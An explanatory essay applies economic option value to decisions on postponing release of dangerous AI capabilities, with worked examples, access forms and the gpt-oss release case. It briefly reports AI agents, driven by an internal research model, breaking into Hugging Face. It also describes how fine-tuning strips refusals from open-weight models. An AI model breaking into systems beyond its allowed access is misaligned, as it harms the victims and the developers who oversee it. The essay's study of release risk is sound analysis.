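# Option value and irreversibility: the case for postponing access to dangerous AI capabilities

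## The decision to release or wait, and the argument in five premises

Option value is the worth of being able to decide later, with better information, instead of committing now. Economists developed the idea for irreversible projects. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one founding paper in 1974, and Claude Henry published another that year. The typical case was wild land that an owner could build on or leave alone. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the reasoning to business investment in 1994. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, summarizes their result that making an irreversible commitment with an uncertain outcome and flexible timing is like exercising a financial option, because it gives up the freedom to do something else later.

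Since 2023, researchers have applied this reasoning to AI, particularly to the choice between releasing a dangerous capability now and withholding it until its developer knows more.

### The decision

Suppose a developer, or a government with authority over one, has a model with a new capability that lets it find security flaws in software much faster than people can. The maintainers of a hospital's records system could use it to find and repair flaws in their code, but a criminal could use it to find the same flaws and break in. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls such technology dual-use and describes the same problem in biology, where tools that could transform health care might also help someone build a bioweapon.

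The developer does not know how large the harm would be. Tests can show what the model can do, but the harm also depends on who uses it and how fast everyone else reacts. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of release decisions, lists quantities that are needed for such a decision but that nobody has measured. They include the number of attackers who could act only because of a public release and the time defenders need to turn access into working protection, since a repair protects nobody until the people who run the software install it.

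Some developers already face this choice. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources for the claim that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public.

### Forms of access

Release here means making a capability available to people outside the developer, in any form from access for a few vetted users to public download. The forms differ mainly in what the developer can still do afterwards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges them in six levels from fully closed to fully open, but four forms are enough for the argument about waiting.

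With internal use, only the developer's own staff work with the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. The model has not yet been released, but it can still do harm. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Commey reports that OpenAI investigated and identified the main driver as a research model that existed only inside the company.

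The developer can next admit a small number of vetted users, such as security teams or outside researchers. If it admits defenders before the public, it opens a defender-first window. Solaiman calls vetting unreliable once the chosen users have the model file on their own machines, because they can pass it on. Leaks can also disrupt a planned sequence. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

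Hosted access can also be open to anyone with an account. Users send requests and receive answers, while the model stays on the provider's computers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the reasoning behind this arrangement to Toby Shevlane's idea of structured access, in which a controlled interface lets the developer enforce rules of use, monitor activity and revoke access. The provider usually adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. But in tests described in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. A provider that notices the attack can at least close the account or change the filter.

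The last form of release is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that whoever holds the weights can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour, and that the original provider can no longer enforce its safeguards on everyone. Many people can't afford the hardware to run a large model at first. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, put the chips needed to run Meta's large Llama 3.1 model at no less than $200,000. But the file remains available to anyone who can afford the hardware later.

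A developer can move through these forms in order. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a staged release that begins with hosted access for trusted partners or the public, to look for dangerous features, and ends with publishing the weights if the developer is confident that little systemic risk remains. The stages can be short. According to Commey, the Chinese developer Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. "Waiting" can therefore mean keeping a model inside the company or serving millions of users while holding back the weights.

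### Postponing and refusing

Postponing release differs from refusing permanently because a developer that postpones plans to decide again, on some date or after some event, and would release if the news were good. For months, the two may look the same to outsiders.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its weights, adopted a policy in December 2026 that shows what a postponement can look like on paper. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese news report, the policy sorts models by comparison with what others have built:

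- If a model is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model, DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish its weights.
- If it matches or beats that model but falls short of the world frontier, DeepSeek must analyse it against set red lines, reduce the risks and obtain explicit approval. Before publishing weights it must also test the model with its guardrails off, and consider a staged release.
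- If it reaches the world frontier, the weights stay private unless DeepSeek can show, and record internally, a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

Even the strictest of these rules is a postponement, because it describes the evidence that would end the hold. It sets no date, though, and DeepSeek itself judges the evidence.

Mills reports that some people inside OpenAI and Anthropic ask whether the companies should go further and stop releasing future frontier models to the public altogether, keeping them for internal use. That would be a refusal, and it would have to be defended on the grounds that the expected harm outweighs the benefit and that no likely finding would reverse this. Option value cannot justify a permanent refusal, because it comes entirely from the chance that the developer will later choose differently, and a permanent refusal gives up that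 chance just as release does.

### The now-or-never sum

The usual way to weigh an uncertain decision is to calculate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A ticket with a one-in-four chance of paying 100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 25.

Discounting means counting a benefit next year as worth somewhat less than the same benefit today, partly because people would rather have it sooner and partly because it may never arrive. A discount factor of 0.9 means that 10 units in the next period count as 9 now. The same factor applies to harms.

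The calculations in the following sections all build on one standard example with two periods. Four quantities describe it:

- *b* is the benefit of the released capability in each period. Here *b* = 10.
- *d* is the harm in each period if the capability proves dangerous. Here *d* = 30.
- *p* is the probability that it is dangerous. Here *p* = 0.25.
- δ is the discount factor for the second period. Here δ = 0.9.

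The units and the length of a period are arbitrary, though the length should fit the discount factor. Commey assumes a discount rate of 0.35 a year, purely for illustration, which makes a benefit one year away worth about 70 percent of the same benefit today. At that rate, a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a period of three to four months.

Suppose the developer must release now or never. If the capability is safe, each period brings 10. If it is dangerous, the benefit still arrives but so does the harm, and each period brings 10 − 30 = −20. The expected net benefit per period is

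0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−20) = 2.5,

or, more briefly, *b* − *pd* = 10 − 7.5. Over both periods that makes 2.5 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 4.75. Withholding for good yields zero, if one ignores the harm a model can do inside the company. So release looks right, and it goes on looking right as long as *p* stays below *b*/*d*, which is one third.

The example is crude because it treats a capability as either dangerous or not, keeps the harm the same in every period, and makes no allowance for a rare catastrophe. Apart from these simplifications, the now-or-never sum may mislead because it counts the second-period loss in full but includes no action that could avoid it. The average of 4.75 combines a three-in-four chance of gaining 19 with a one-in-four chance of losing 38. In the bad case, nearly half of the loss falls in the second period, when the developer may well know that it made a mistake.

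Expected-value optimisation can handle a sequence of decisions as long as "wait, then decide" is on the list of actions. *Metis AI* attributes the omission to expected-value optimisation itself, which it says treats a decision as a one-shot calculation, but the fault lies in listing only two actions, release and refuse.

Another way to make a sum reflect irreversibility is to subtract a penalty for it. Commey's model adds up discounted benefits and harms, then subtracts a one-time penalty for losses that persist because nobody can recall the copies. In the baseline, this penalty is 0.38 units for open weights with safeguards, 0.52 for nearly unrestricted weights and zero for hosted access. The laboratory in that model commits to a policy and its timing at the outset, so it cannot change course in response to later findings. The argument for waiting concerns a separate loss, the loss of the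 chance to respond to such findings. One can estimate this loss from *b*, *d*, *p* and the quality of the future information, without choosing a penalty in advance.

### The argument for waiting

The argument has five premises.

1. Nobody can undo the release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, holds that developers lose control once they publish weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe public weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction as "irreversibly proliferated". If a developer could call a capability back at no cost, it could release at once and withdraw on bad news.

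2. Waiting will teach something that could change the decision. The lesson might come from further tests, or from research done elsewhere. It has to be big enough to matter: a finding that moves *p* from 0.25 to 0.30 leaves the expected net benefit at 1 per period, and the developer releases anyway. A developer that waits one period, learns nothing and then releases ends up with 2.25 instead of 4.75.

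3. The choice stays open meanwhile. A rival may publish a comparable model, or a thief may take the weights, and after that the developer no longer decides whether the world has the capability. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, takes from the management literature the warning that not every sequence of decisions contains a real option. The holder needs a credible right to decide later.

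4. What waiting costs is less than what the learning is worth. The cost of delay consists of the benefits that people go without, including any protection the capability would have given them. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* states the usual result for firms: before an irreversible investment with uncertain returns, they should generally demand more than a sum that comes out just above zero. How much more depends on the case, and a large enough benefit justifies going ahead at once.

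5. Someone will act on what the waiting teaches. If the developer will release on a fixed date whatever the tests show, the tests have no value for this decision. The same holds if it will go on withholding whatever they show. The later decision has to be a real one, with both answers possible.

If all five premises hold, the developer does better by waiting, even though a calculation that treats the choice as now or never favours release. The next section quantifies the advantage of waiting.

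The argument can fail at any of the five premises, and it may fail for one form of access but hold for another, since a provider can close a hosted service but cannot recall downloaded files. Even if it fails, there may be other reasons to withhold the capability. Someone who puts *p* at one half, for example, has an expected-value case for withholding that does not depend on option value. If the argument succeeds, it supports waiting but does not show that the capability is dangerous. In the standard example, the developer that waits still thinks the odds are three to one that the capability is safe, and expects to release it one period later.

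## Quasi-option value and real option value, worked with numbers

### From forests to factories

The reasoning began with decisions about land use. Cost-benefit analysts assessing a dam or a road commonly replaced each uncertain future benefit with an average, then decided as though they would never learn more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that this may seem irrational but says that generations of analysts, including himself, did it.

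He and Kenneth Arrow had found the flaw two decades earlier. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that uncertainty about environmental damage can lower an activity's net benefit, and that an efficient policy then restricts the activity somewhat. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, recounts their finding that preserving a wilderness has extra value once the decision maker recognises that the wilderness's true worth may become clear later. They called this extra value "quasi-option value".

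Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result from the case of a proposed ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with averages take irreversible decisions more often than they should. The proof covers risk-neutral planners, who care only about expected value. Economists still call the result by the name Henry gave it, the irreversibility effect. Under certain conditions, the prospect of learning favours taking less of an irreversible action now.

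W. Michael Hanemann later put the two models into simpler notation. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use it to describe an owner who decides how much of a tract to develop now and how much later. The owner knows the present benefits of each choice but not the future ones. Benefits rise in proportion to the developed area, so the best choice in either period is to develop everything or nothing. They then add "a very important assumption", that the owner learns just as much whether or not development has begun. They defend it with the example of a wild species, whose value is discovered through research into its medicinal or other properties, not by building on its habitat. The equivalent for AI is learning about harm by waiting, testing and doing research, without wider release. Some dangers may show up only in use, and for those the assumption fails.

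Fisher and Hanemann applied the model to a wild relative of corn from the mountains of the Mexican state of Jalisco. The plant is perennial, and breeders might be able to pass that trait to farmed corn. Their partly hypothetical example assumes a 25 percent chance that preserving the habitat yields any future benefit, and a 90 percent chance that developing it does. On average, future development is worth $3.111 billion and future preservation $0.763 billion, so an analyst who used only these averages would develop the habitat immediately if doing so brought any gain today. But an owner who waits can find out whether the corn is valuable, and this chance to learn is worth $0.328 billion. The owner should develop now only if today's gain exceeds that amount.

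Dixit and Pindyck arrived at a related idea through finance, in their 1994 book and in a short introduction, *The New Option View of Investment* (1995). An example from the book, which *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through again, concerns a firm that can spend 1,600 on a factory. The factory will make one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will move to either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the firm has these choices:

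- Building now is worth 600.
- Committing now to build next year, whatever the price, is worth 545.
- Waiting for the new price, and building only if it has risen, is worth 773.

The firm should wait, although the factory looks profitable today. Waiting a year costs it about 55, because it gives up one sale at 200 but saves about 145 by paying for the factory later. In return, it can avoid building if the price turns out to be 100. If the firm is going to wait anyway, knowing the price before it decides whether to build is worth 227. Subtracting the cost of delay leaves it 173 better off than building now (figures are rounded). The 227 is the quasi-option value, and the 173 is the real option value, which is what Dixit and Pindyck mean by the value of the option.

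### Two definitions

For some years economists disagreed about whether quasi-option value and real option value were the same quantity. Fisher argued in 1997 that the formulas were equivalent. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework*, Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that his argument rested partly on a faulty inequality and that the two values agree only in special cases, which Fisher then conceded.

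Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, uses a two-period model to distinguish quasi-option value from real option value. His example is preserving or altering an ecosystem, but the model applies just as well to a developer that withholds or releases a capability. Let *x*₁ equal 1 if the developer releases in the first period and 0 if it withholds, and define *x*₂ the same way for the second period. Because the release is irreversible, *x*₂ must equal 1 if *x*₁ does.

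The payoff in the first period is *u*₁(*x*₁). The payoff in the second, already discounted, is *u*₂(*x*₁, *x*₂, θ), where θ stands for the unknown fact, in this case whether the capability is dangerous. E means the expected value over the possible values of θ, and max means the better of the two choices open in the second period, *x*₂ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1. In slightly simplified notation, the developer can compare these values:

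- Release now: *R* = *u*₁(1) + E[*u*₂(1, 1, θ)]
- Never release: *N* = *u*₁(0) + E[*u*₂(0, 0, θ)]
- Wait, learn nothing, then decide: *W* = *u*₁(0) + max E[*u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)]
- Wait, learn θ, then decide: *L* = *u*₁(0) + E[max *u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)]

The formulas for *W* and *L* contain the same terms, with E and max in the opposite order. A developer that learns nothing averages over the good and bad cases and then makes one choice for both, while a developer that learns θ makes the best choice in each case before averaging. Choosing separately for each case can't do worse than making one choice for all of them, so *L* is never smaller than *W*. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, and Fisher and Hanemann's proof relies on it.

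The definitions follow:

- Quasi-option value = *L* − *W*
- Real option value = max(*R*, *L*) − max(*R*, *N*)

Quasi-option value is the value of what the developer will learn, given that it has not taken the irreversible step. It is how much better a developer does if it waits and learns something than if it waits and learns nothing. Real option value is how much better the developer can do when it is free to wait and learn than when it must release now or never. It already accounts for any loss from waiting, and Traeger calls it the "net value of preservation under learning".

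Neither quantity can be negative, because extra information or an extra choice can't hurt someone who is free to ignore it. If the real option value is positive, the developer should wait, but the quasi-option value can be positive even when releasing at once is clearly right.

Writers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, cites Traeger's result that the two values differ but treats them as the same in its conclusion. Readers of a claim about "the option value of waiting" therefore have to check whether the author has already subtracted the cost of delay.

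### The standard example

In the standard example, *b* = 10, *d* = 30, *p* = 0.25 and δ = 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real capability. Suppose first that waiting one period reveals for certain whether the capability is dangerous.

| Course of action | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now (*R*) | 1.9 × 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Never release (*N*) | | 0 |
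| Wait, learn nothing, release (*W*) | 0.9 × 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Wait, learn, release only if safe (*L*) | 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 | 6.75 |

The quasi-option value is 6.75 − 2.25 = 4.5. This is the expected second-period loss that knowledge prevents, a loss of 20 with probability 0.25, discounted by a factor of 0.9. Delay forgoes the expected net benefit of the first period, which is 4.75 − 2.25 = 2.5. The real option value is 6.75 − 4.75 = 2.0, which is also the quasi-option value minus the forgone benefit, 4.5 − 2.5.

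The developer should therefore wait, even though releasing now has a positive expected value. It should be willing to give up as much as 2.0 further units to wait, for instance in testing costs.

The example also shows that quasi-option value can mislead when used alone. A developer that compares only the 4.5 from learning with the 4.75 from immediate release will release, and end up 2.0 units worse off than if it had waited. The comparison omits the 2.25 that the developer could still earn next period without learning anything, which Traeger calls the simple option value. His rule is to release only if the net present value of release exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Here 4.75 is less than 4.5 + 2.25 = 6.75.

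*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* argues on these grounds that quasi-option value has little practical use. Using it alone leads to bad decisions on projects where the decision is close. It also does not depend on the benefit available today, so it stays the same as that benefit grows and the case for waiting weakens. The paper points out that once an analyst adds the correction, the result is the same as Dixit and Pindyck's.

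Traeger agrees that real option value gives the simpler decision rule, but he thinks quasi-option value is more useful for explaining a decision because it separates the gain from learning from the cost of waiting. The separation seems worth keeping for AI release, because people who disagree about a postponement often disagree about only one of the two, and the figure of 2.0 doesn't show which.

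The table shows how the values change with the probability of danger, which makes the difference between them easier to see. Everything else in the standard example stays fixed.

| Chance of danger | Release now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Real option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13.3 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
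| One third | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.50 | −9.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

At a 10 percent chance of danger, learning would be worth 1.8 to a developer that waited, but waiting gives up 7, so the developer should release. Waiting is better once the chance of danger passes about 21 percent. Between there and one third, a developer that had to choose now or never should release, but one that can wait should wait. Quasi-option value and real option value both peak at one third, where releasing and never releasing have the same expected payoff and any news would decide the choice.

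If the chance of danger is above one third, a developer that had to decide now or never would refuse to release the capability. The quasi-option value and the real option value are then equal, because the developer would not release on present evidence either now or later, and so loses nothing by waiting. At a 50 percent chance of danger, the option is worth 4.5, all of it from the possibility that the capability turns out to be safe and the developer releases it. In this range, option value is a reason against refusing permanently.

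A developer that has listed all these courses of action and picked the best one doesn't need to add a separate option value. A textbook by Freeman and colleagues, quoted by the OECD, describes quasi-option value as a benefit of using a better decision procedure and says an analyst cannot estimate it separately and add it to a cost-benefit calculation. If an analyst values "wait, then decide" at 6.75 and then adds another 4.5 for waiting, they count the benefit of learning twice.

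#### If the developer could undo the release

Suppose the developer could withdraw the capability without loss and still learned the truth after one period. It could then release now, collect an expected 2.5 in the first period, and continue in the second only if the news was good, for a total expected value of 2.5 + 6.75 = 9.25. Waiting is still worth 6.75, so it would be a mistake. The developer would learn the same thing either way, but by waiting it would lose the first period's expected benefit.

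*The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* likewise argues that uncertainty does not affect when a firm should invest if it can fully reverse the investment. In the standard example, making the release irreversible lowers its value from 9.25 to 4.75. The difference of 4.5 is again the quasi-option value, because a developer that can't withdraw the capability gets no use from what it learns.

#### If waiting may miss the danger

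One period of waiting will rarely settle the question for certain. Let *q* be the probability that waiting reveals the danger if there is one, and suppose that it never raises a false alarm. If nothing turns up, the developer releases. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (7.5 − 5 × (1 − *q*)) = 0.9 × (2.5 + 5*q*).

The 7.5 is the expected benefit from a safe capability. The 5 is the expected loss from a dangerous one, 0.25 × 20, which the developer suffers only when the danger goes unnoticed. Waiting beats releasing now if 0.9 × (2.5 + 5*q*) exceeds 4.75, that is, when *q* is greater than 5/9 (about 56 percent).

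A 50 percent chance of spotting a real danger (*q* = 0.5) isn't enough to justify waiting, which is then worth 4.5, slightly less than release. At *q* = 0.8, waiting is worth 5.85, and a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 25 percent to about 6 percent.

If waiting also produces false alarms that lead the developer to withhold one safe capability in ten, *q* has to exceed about 71 percent rather than 5/9. The 5/9 threshold applies only to the numbers in this example. But calculating it replaces the vague question of whether the developer will know more later with one the developer can at least try to answer before postponing: if this model is dangerous, how likely are the planned tests to show it by the planned date?

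The news must also be able to change the decision. Graham-Tomasi finds in a more general model that quasi-option value is zero if all the possible news is good or all of it is bad, because the decision maker would act the same way regardless. In the standard example, learning would have no value if the harm from a dangerous capability were 8 instead of 30, because the developer would release it anyway for the benefit of 10.

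Slow learning also weakens the case for waiting. Traeger gives an example in which a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Starting at once is worth 1, and waiting to learn the return is worth 1.5 times the discount factor, so waiting is better only if the discount factor is above two thirds. In the standard example, with certain learning, the threshold is one half.

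These results hold for an all-or-nothing choice. If a developer can choose how much to release, the prospect of learning more later does not always favour releasing less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* discusses a condition, due to Epstein, under which it does.

#### How large the value is in practice

Economists have had little success measuring these quantities outside worked examples. The OECD found only a handful of studies. One of them, by Bulte and colleagues (2002), estimated the quasi-option value of tropical forest in Costa Rica. It found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified conserving more of it, but that this mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to people in other countries.

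A survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa provides contrary evidence. Corrigan, Kling and Zhao (2008) estimated how much compensation people would need to commit to an improvement now, instead of waiting a year to learn more about its worth. The compensation came to over 75 percent of their average willingness to pay for the improvement. The sample was small, at 158, and the answers were hypothetical.

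The Costa Rican result suggests that if the harm from an AI capability is uncertain by a factor of several, a better estimate of that harm may change the decision more than refining the option calculation would, though waiting is one way to get a better estimate.

### Risk aversion and precaution

The term "option value" is older than Arrow and Fisher's paper and first meant something different. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod used it for the amount, beyond the expected value of using a good, that people attach to keeping the good available when they are unsure of future demand or supply. For example, someone might pay towards a park they may never visit. Graham-Tomasi explains that later research traced this value to risk aversion, the willingness to accept a lower expected value to avoid a gamble. Fisher adds that Weisbrod's value is essentially static and can be negative. Arrow and Fisher's value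 does not require risk aversion and comes entirely from learning over time.

The case for waiting in the standard example does not depend on risk aversion, so it cannot be dismissed as timidity. Releasing now either gains 19 or loses 38, while waiting to learn gains either 9 or nothing. A developer that cares only about the average outcome prefers to wait, because waiting gains 6.75 on average and releasing now gains 4.75. A risk-averse developer has a further reason to wait, because the outcomes vary less.

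Risk aversion can also support refusing to release even when the developer expects to learn nothing by waiting. A sufficiently risk-averse developer would prefer a certain zero to the gamble with an average of 4.75. That preference might be reasonable where a loss could be catastrophic. But waiting would not change it, and a developer that holds back for this reason should say so, because it has no particular date in mind for reconsidering.

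The precautionary principle also resembles option value. In the version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The OECD presents quasi-option value as a more formal treatment of precaution, and both ideas start from uncertainty and irreversibility. But the precautionary principle still applies when nobody expects to learn anything, whereas quasi-option value is then zero because, in the OECD's words, "there is nothing to be gained by delay" if ignorance cannot be resolved.

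Option value can count against a precaution. Some people argue that governments should delay cutting greenhouse gas emissions because climate science is advancing quickly and money spent on controls can't be recovered. The OECD replies that warming is also irreversible and damage builds up during the delay, so an analyst has to weigh two irreversible losses against each other. The cautious-sounding choice therefore doesn't always keep more options open. Withholding an AI capability usually does, because the developer can still release it later, but this depends on what else happens in the meantime.

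### Learning and preparing

A developer might also wait so that other people can get ready. Software maintainers could repair their code, or hospitals could replace systems too old to repair. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, says that delay can beat acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the action itself will have become more beneficial. Preparation makes the action more beneficial, and it can do so even if nobody ever finds out how dangerous the capability was. It therefore differs from learning by waiting, which improves the decision, although people often describe preparation as preserving option value too.

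To isolate the effect of preparation, suppose that the developer learns nothing by waiting, but defences improve with time. In the standard example, let the harm from a dangerous capability fall from 30 in the first period to 15 in the second, whether or not the developer has already released it. The expected net benefit in the second period is then 10 − 0.25 × 15 = 6.25.

- Releasing now is worth 2.5 + 0.9 × 6.25 = 8.125.
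- Waiting and then releasing is worth 0.9 × 6.25 = 5.625.

Waiting is worth 2.5 less than releasing now, a loss equal to the first period's entire net benefit. The improvement in defences is large, but the developer gets it either way, so it gives no reason to wait. With perfect learning, the developer would release the capability only if it was safe, and waiting would be worth 6.75, still less than the 8.125 from releasing now. Better defences make learning less valuable because the mistake it would prevent does less harm, so the quasi-option value drops from 4.5 to 1.125.

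So the benefits of learning and preparing can't simply be added, because they aren't independent. If defenders will soon halve the harm anyway, the developer has less reason to postpone release to learn how large the harm is.

Preparation can justify delay even without learning if release in the first period would bring a net loss. Suppose the chance of danger is 0.4 instead of 0.25. In the first period, before the defences improve, release brings 10 − 12 = −2 on average. In the second it brings 10 − 6 = 4, or 3.6 after discounting. Releasing now is therefore worth −2 + 3.6 = 1.6, while waiting is worth 3.6. The developer should wait until the second period, and it can plan to do so from the start because the decision doesn't depend on new information.

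In the other case, early release does lasting damage, because criminals who get the capability before the defences are ready might break into systems and stay there until repairs come too late. Suppose the harm therefore stays at 30 in the second period after early release, and falls to 15 only if the developer has waited. Releasing now is then worth the original 4.75 and waiting is worth 5.625, so preparation alone justifies the delay. A defender-first window relies on this kind of reasoning. Its value depends on how much harm defenders prevent that they could not have prevented by starting work on the day of public release.

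The two reasons for delay require different evidence and can stop applying at different times. A developer that is waiting to learn needs tests that could reveal danger, and should decide again when the results arrive. If it is waiting for others to prepare, it needs to know how many systems still run the vulnerable software. It can release once the defences are good enough, even if it still puts the chance of danger at one in four.

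## What can and cannot be undone after a release

The calculations so far valued a release at 4.75 if it was permanent and 9.25 if it could be undone without loss. Real releases lie somewhere in between. Michael Aird points out in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that once people have done something, they can never make it true that they didn't. In this strict sense every action is irreversible, including withholding a model, since a month spent without it can't be recovered. If the first premise meant only this, it would apply equally to every option and favour none.

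Aird treats reversibility as a matter of degree, measured by how much of an action's effect would remain if the person responsible came to regret it and changed course. Some effects fade when nobody maintains them, and people can work to undo others. Aird expects fading to matter more in most cases, and he counts an effect as faded once it would probably have come about anyway. For example, if campaigners alert politicians to a problem, the effect fades once the problem becomes obvious to everyone, because the politicians would probably have known about it by then anyway. The effect of publishing a model fades in the same way once attackers could get an equally capable one elsewhere.

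### Degrees of irreversibility

How irreversible a release is depends on how many later choices the developer loses, how long it loses them, and how hard it would be to get them back. A developer that publishes weights can no longer filter requests, close accounts or switch the model off, and that loss lasts as long as anyone wants to run the model. A developer that only provides hosted access keeps all those choices, though using them may be expensive.

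The standard example can express this as a single number. Suppose the developer releases now, finds out after one period whether the capability is dangerous, and withdraws it if so. Let *L* be the loss that remains in the second period despite the withdrawal, including both continuing harm and the cost of withdrawing. The first period is worth 2.5 on average, and a safe capability adds 6.75 in the second, so releasing now is worth

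2.5 + 6.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 × *L* = 9.25 − 0.225*L*.

Waiting is still worth 6.75, so immediate release is better as long as *L* is below about 11. At *L* = 20 withdrawal achieves nothing, because leaving a dangerous capability in circulation also causes a loss of 20 per period, and the value of release falls back to 4.75. A withdrawal that prevents only half of that loss is therefore enough to make immediate release the better choice here. Waiting can be a mistake even when a release is far from fully reversible.

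Four things can outlast a withdrawal:

- *Copies.* People outside the developer's control have the model file and can run it.
- *Knowledge.* People have learned something from the model or about it, such as a software flaw that it found, or simply that such a capability exists.
- *Harm.* A criminal has already published the patients' records or emptied the bank account.
- *Dependence.* Users have built their work or habits around the model. This does no damage while the model stays available, but it raises the cost of taking the model away.

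### Open weights

Downloaded copies of a model run on computers that the developer can't reach. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Removing the model from the main hosting sites makes it harder for new users to get, but doesn't delete the copies people already have. Casper and colleagues report over three million downloads a month of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face alone.

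The developer also cannot repair copies that others have downloaded. A hosted provider can install a fix for all its users at once, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a fix to an open-weight model works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it, and an attacker has no reason to.

Safeguards don't solve the problem either. Filters are separate programs that a user can leave out. Refusals are part of the model itself, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of new examples. Researchers have developed training methods that make this harder, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse their effects. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident.

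Safeguards still have some value even when users can remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or motive to do so, and its main concern is highly motivated attackers. Commey makes the same distinction in his model, assuming for illustration that default safeguards deter 62 percent of misuse by opportunistic attackers and none by sophisticated ones.

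A more durable protection is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the capability. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that this filtering works best for whole areas of science or engineering, and less well for simple tendencies such as toxicity. It also may not be able to separate harmful skills from closely related useful ones. Their example is offensive hacking and defensive security, so filtering is a doubtful remedy for a model that finds software flaws. Developers also have to filter before training, so it doesn't help with a finished model that turns out to be dangerous.

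The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. What they learn remains useful even if they never run the open model again.

Copies of a released model last indefinitely, but they may have an effect only for a time. By Aird's reasoning, a release stops making much difference once an equally capable model is available elsewhere, so the loss of control matters only until then, though any harm done before that remains.

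#### How OpenAI postponed its open-weight model

In July 2025 OpenAI gave irreversibility as its public reason for delaying an open-weight model it had promised for that summer. This was the second delay that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced, and BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes both announcements. In June he said that the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed longer, a reason unrelated to safety. On 11 July, a week before the planned release, he said that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". He gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, as saying that the model "can't be deprecated", meaning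 retired.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that attackers could retrain the model after its release, when OpenAI would be unable to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI therefore had to test what attackers could turn the model into, as well as the version it planned to publish.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI played the part of a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, using the company's own best training methods. One round of training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general ability. Further training aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in attacking computer systems.

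Biology scores rose substantially, but the retrained model beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and by a single point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. No model, including o3, completed an attack on any of the five simulated computer networks built for the tests without hints.

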